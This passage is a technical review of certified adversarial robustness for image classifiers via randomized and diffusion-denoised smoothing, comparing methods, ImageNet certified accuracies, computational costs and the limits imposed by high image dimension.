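Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a published diffusion model. They chose the time t at which the model's noise matches σ, where (1 − α(t))/α(t) = σ², and ran the network once. Its estimate of the clean image approximates the conditional average that an ideal DAE computes, so they were using the diffusion model as a DAE. With a published classifier applied to the denoised image, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71.1 per cent, from a previous best of 57 per cent by any method.

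The full stochastic denoising process, as used in DiffPure, worked less well here than a single denoising step. It produced sharper pictures, but some of the detail it invented belonged to a different kind of object. The classifier recognised the single step's blurred pictures more often. The randomness seems to be part of the problem, because a deterministic process with 18 steps did better than a single step. At σ = 1.0, the deterministic process raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised copies from the single step's 35.8 per cent to 53.8 per cent, but ran the diffusion network 35 times per copy.

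Carlini and colleagues also found that training a denoiser on many noise levels helps even if it is used at only one. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1 per cent accurate when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3 per cent accurate with one trained on the full range. With the single-level denoiser, accuracy fell to 14.5 per cent on weaker noise of σ = 0.25. This fits earlier evidence that a network trained at a single noise level can fail when its input is closer to the clean image than its training inputs were.

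### Certified accuracy since 2022

Denoising leaves errors, and several later methods train the classifier to handle them. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify denoised images whose content has changed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the most damaging errors. It changes random noise slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, then trains the classifier on the result.

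*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. An attacker might try to manipulate this choice, so the method also smooths the network that makes it. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which the chosen σ stays the same and the radius within which the label stays the same.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. If a row lists clean accuracy as a range, its results use the best σ for each radius.

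| System | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise, 2019 | 44–67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Specially trained denoiser, 2020 | 38–60 | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Diffusion model, σ = 0.25, 2022 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion model, σ = 0.5, 2022 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion model, σ = 1.0, 2022 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
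| σ chosen for each image, 2025 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |
| Classifier trained on denoising errors, 2025 | 68–79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

In the rows for the diffusion model, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 makes larger radii possible but lowers clean accuracy from 82.8 to 60.0 per cent. The same classifier reaches 88.6 per cent without noise. The zeros appear because 10,000 copies limit the radius to 3.2σ, which is 0.8 at σ = 0.25.

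The last row has the highest figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, which gives a sampling error of four to five points. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a fixed σ suited to each radius did better at all four radii than choosing σ for each image. Choosing σ for each image is useful when one system has to handle both small and large perturbations.

A separate denoiser isn't always necessary. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, an earlier method that trains the classifier adversarially for smoothing, without a denoiser, reached a certified accuracy of 74.9 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for Hedayatnia and colleagues' system. At a radius of 1.0, their system did better, with 46.6 per cent against 39.6 per cent.

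Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, combine the two networks into one. They train it to give similar internal codes to copies of an image with slightly different amounts of the same noise, then train it to predict the labels. The combined network never produces a denoised image. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.3 per cent higher on average than Carlini and colleagues' method, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

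### Smoothing features instead of labels

Vision-language models produce text, so a vote over a fixed set of labels does not suit them. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, apply the idea to such a model's image encoder and the embeddings, or features, that it computes. They average the features of many noisy copies and prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between this average for an attacked image and the features of the clean one. If s is the average similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image, then for perturbations of length ε the bound is

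2Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − ε/σ) − 1.

For s = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the similarity stays above 0.5 for perturbations up to a length of 0.49.

Existing encoders do not handle noise well, so Xia and colleagues placed a small denoiser before the encoder and a small network after it to correct the features. With CLIP as the encoder, certified classification accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 37.0 per cent with neither addition, 42.9 with only the correction, 61.5 with only the denoiser and 72.6 with both. Ordinary smoothing with the same additions reached 73.3 per cent. The test used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.

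The guarantee was much weaker for matching photographs to captions, because many captions are similar and a small change in the features can alter the best match. With CLIP, at most 9.3 per cent of the best matches were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5.

Xia and colleagues also report high accuracy under actual attacks, but some of these results should be read with caution. With CLIP, increasing the perturbation size from 0.5 to 16 lowered classification accuracy under the stronger attack only from 86.8 to 86.2 per cent. Athalye and colleagues list a success rate that hardly rises with the size limit as one sign that an attack is missing errors. This problem does not affect the certified figures, because they don't depend on any attack.

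### Cost and confidence

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Sun and colleagues, using a diffusion model, needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 10,000 copies, and 23 seconds when they also chose σ. Lei and colleagues report that a method with several denoising steps and extra voting took 52 minutes for one ImageNet photograph.

Predicting a label without calculating a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds, though it abstained on 12 per cent of images. An attacker can also force abstentions by using a perturbation slightly shorter than the radius to bring the vote close to a tie.

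*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. Unless the error of that approximation has a known bound, the method only estimates the radius and doesn't guarantee it.

A certificate from sampling has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1 per cent per image. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that greater confidence would require far more copies. It instead proposes large networks with a limit on their gain, which give guarantees without sampling. The objection about the number of copies seems overstated. When all copies agree, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for the same radius.

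### Small radii in many dimensions

On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation within an l-infinity limit of 8/255 can have an l2 length of up to √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74. At an l2 radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues certified 8.8 per cent of images, or 7.3 per cent with σ fixed at 1.0. DiffPure keeps about 46 per cent accuracy under strong attacks within the l-infinity limit. The gap is partly because the certificate also has to cover many perturbations that the l-infinity limit forbids, and some of it may come from errors that attacks have not found.

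On larger images, a given l2 radius allows even less change per pixel. Raising every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by one step on the 0–255 scale moves it an l2 distance of 1.52, roughly the radius at which Carlini and colleagues certified 38.1 per cent of images.

Using another type of noise would not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the noise is drawn independently for each of d components, the l-infinity radius one can certify from the label probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. For two labels and p = 0.99, the paper's bound is 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√d, so no such noise could do more than about three times as well. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers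 any noise distribution, including correlated noise. It shows that a fixed l-infinity guarantee for all base classifiers requires noise that eventually obscures the image as d grows.

Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution need not weaken the guarantee. If a photograph has twice as many pixels in each direction, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise and keeps the content of the smaller picture. A classifier can therefore tolerate twice the σ, which doubles the l2 radius. The l-infinity radius, which limits how much every pixel can change, stays the same.

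### Changes outside the radius

Many structured changes are far too large for these certificates. Turning a patch of 5 by 5 pixels from black to white in a colour photograph is a change with an l2 length of √75 ≈ 8.7, nearly three times the largest radius in the table. Shifting a picture by one pixel can also have a large l2 length, although people would hardly notice the shift. Even faint camera noise is often too large. For example, stripes that typically change each value by 0.01 have a length of 3.9 in a 224-by-224 colour photograph. The vote may still give the right label, since nobody chose the stripes to cause an error, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

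Other kinds of change need their own certificates. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) cites smoothing methods for image transformations and for attacks that alter only a few pixels. One method for few-pixel attacks uses randomised ablation, which hides pixels at random, like the masking noise of the first DAEs.
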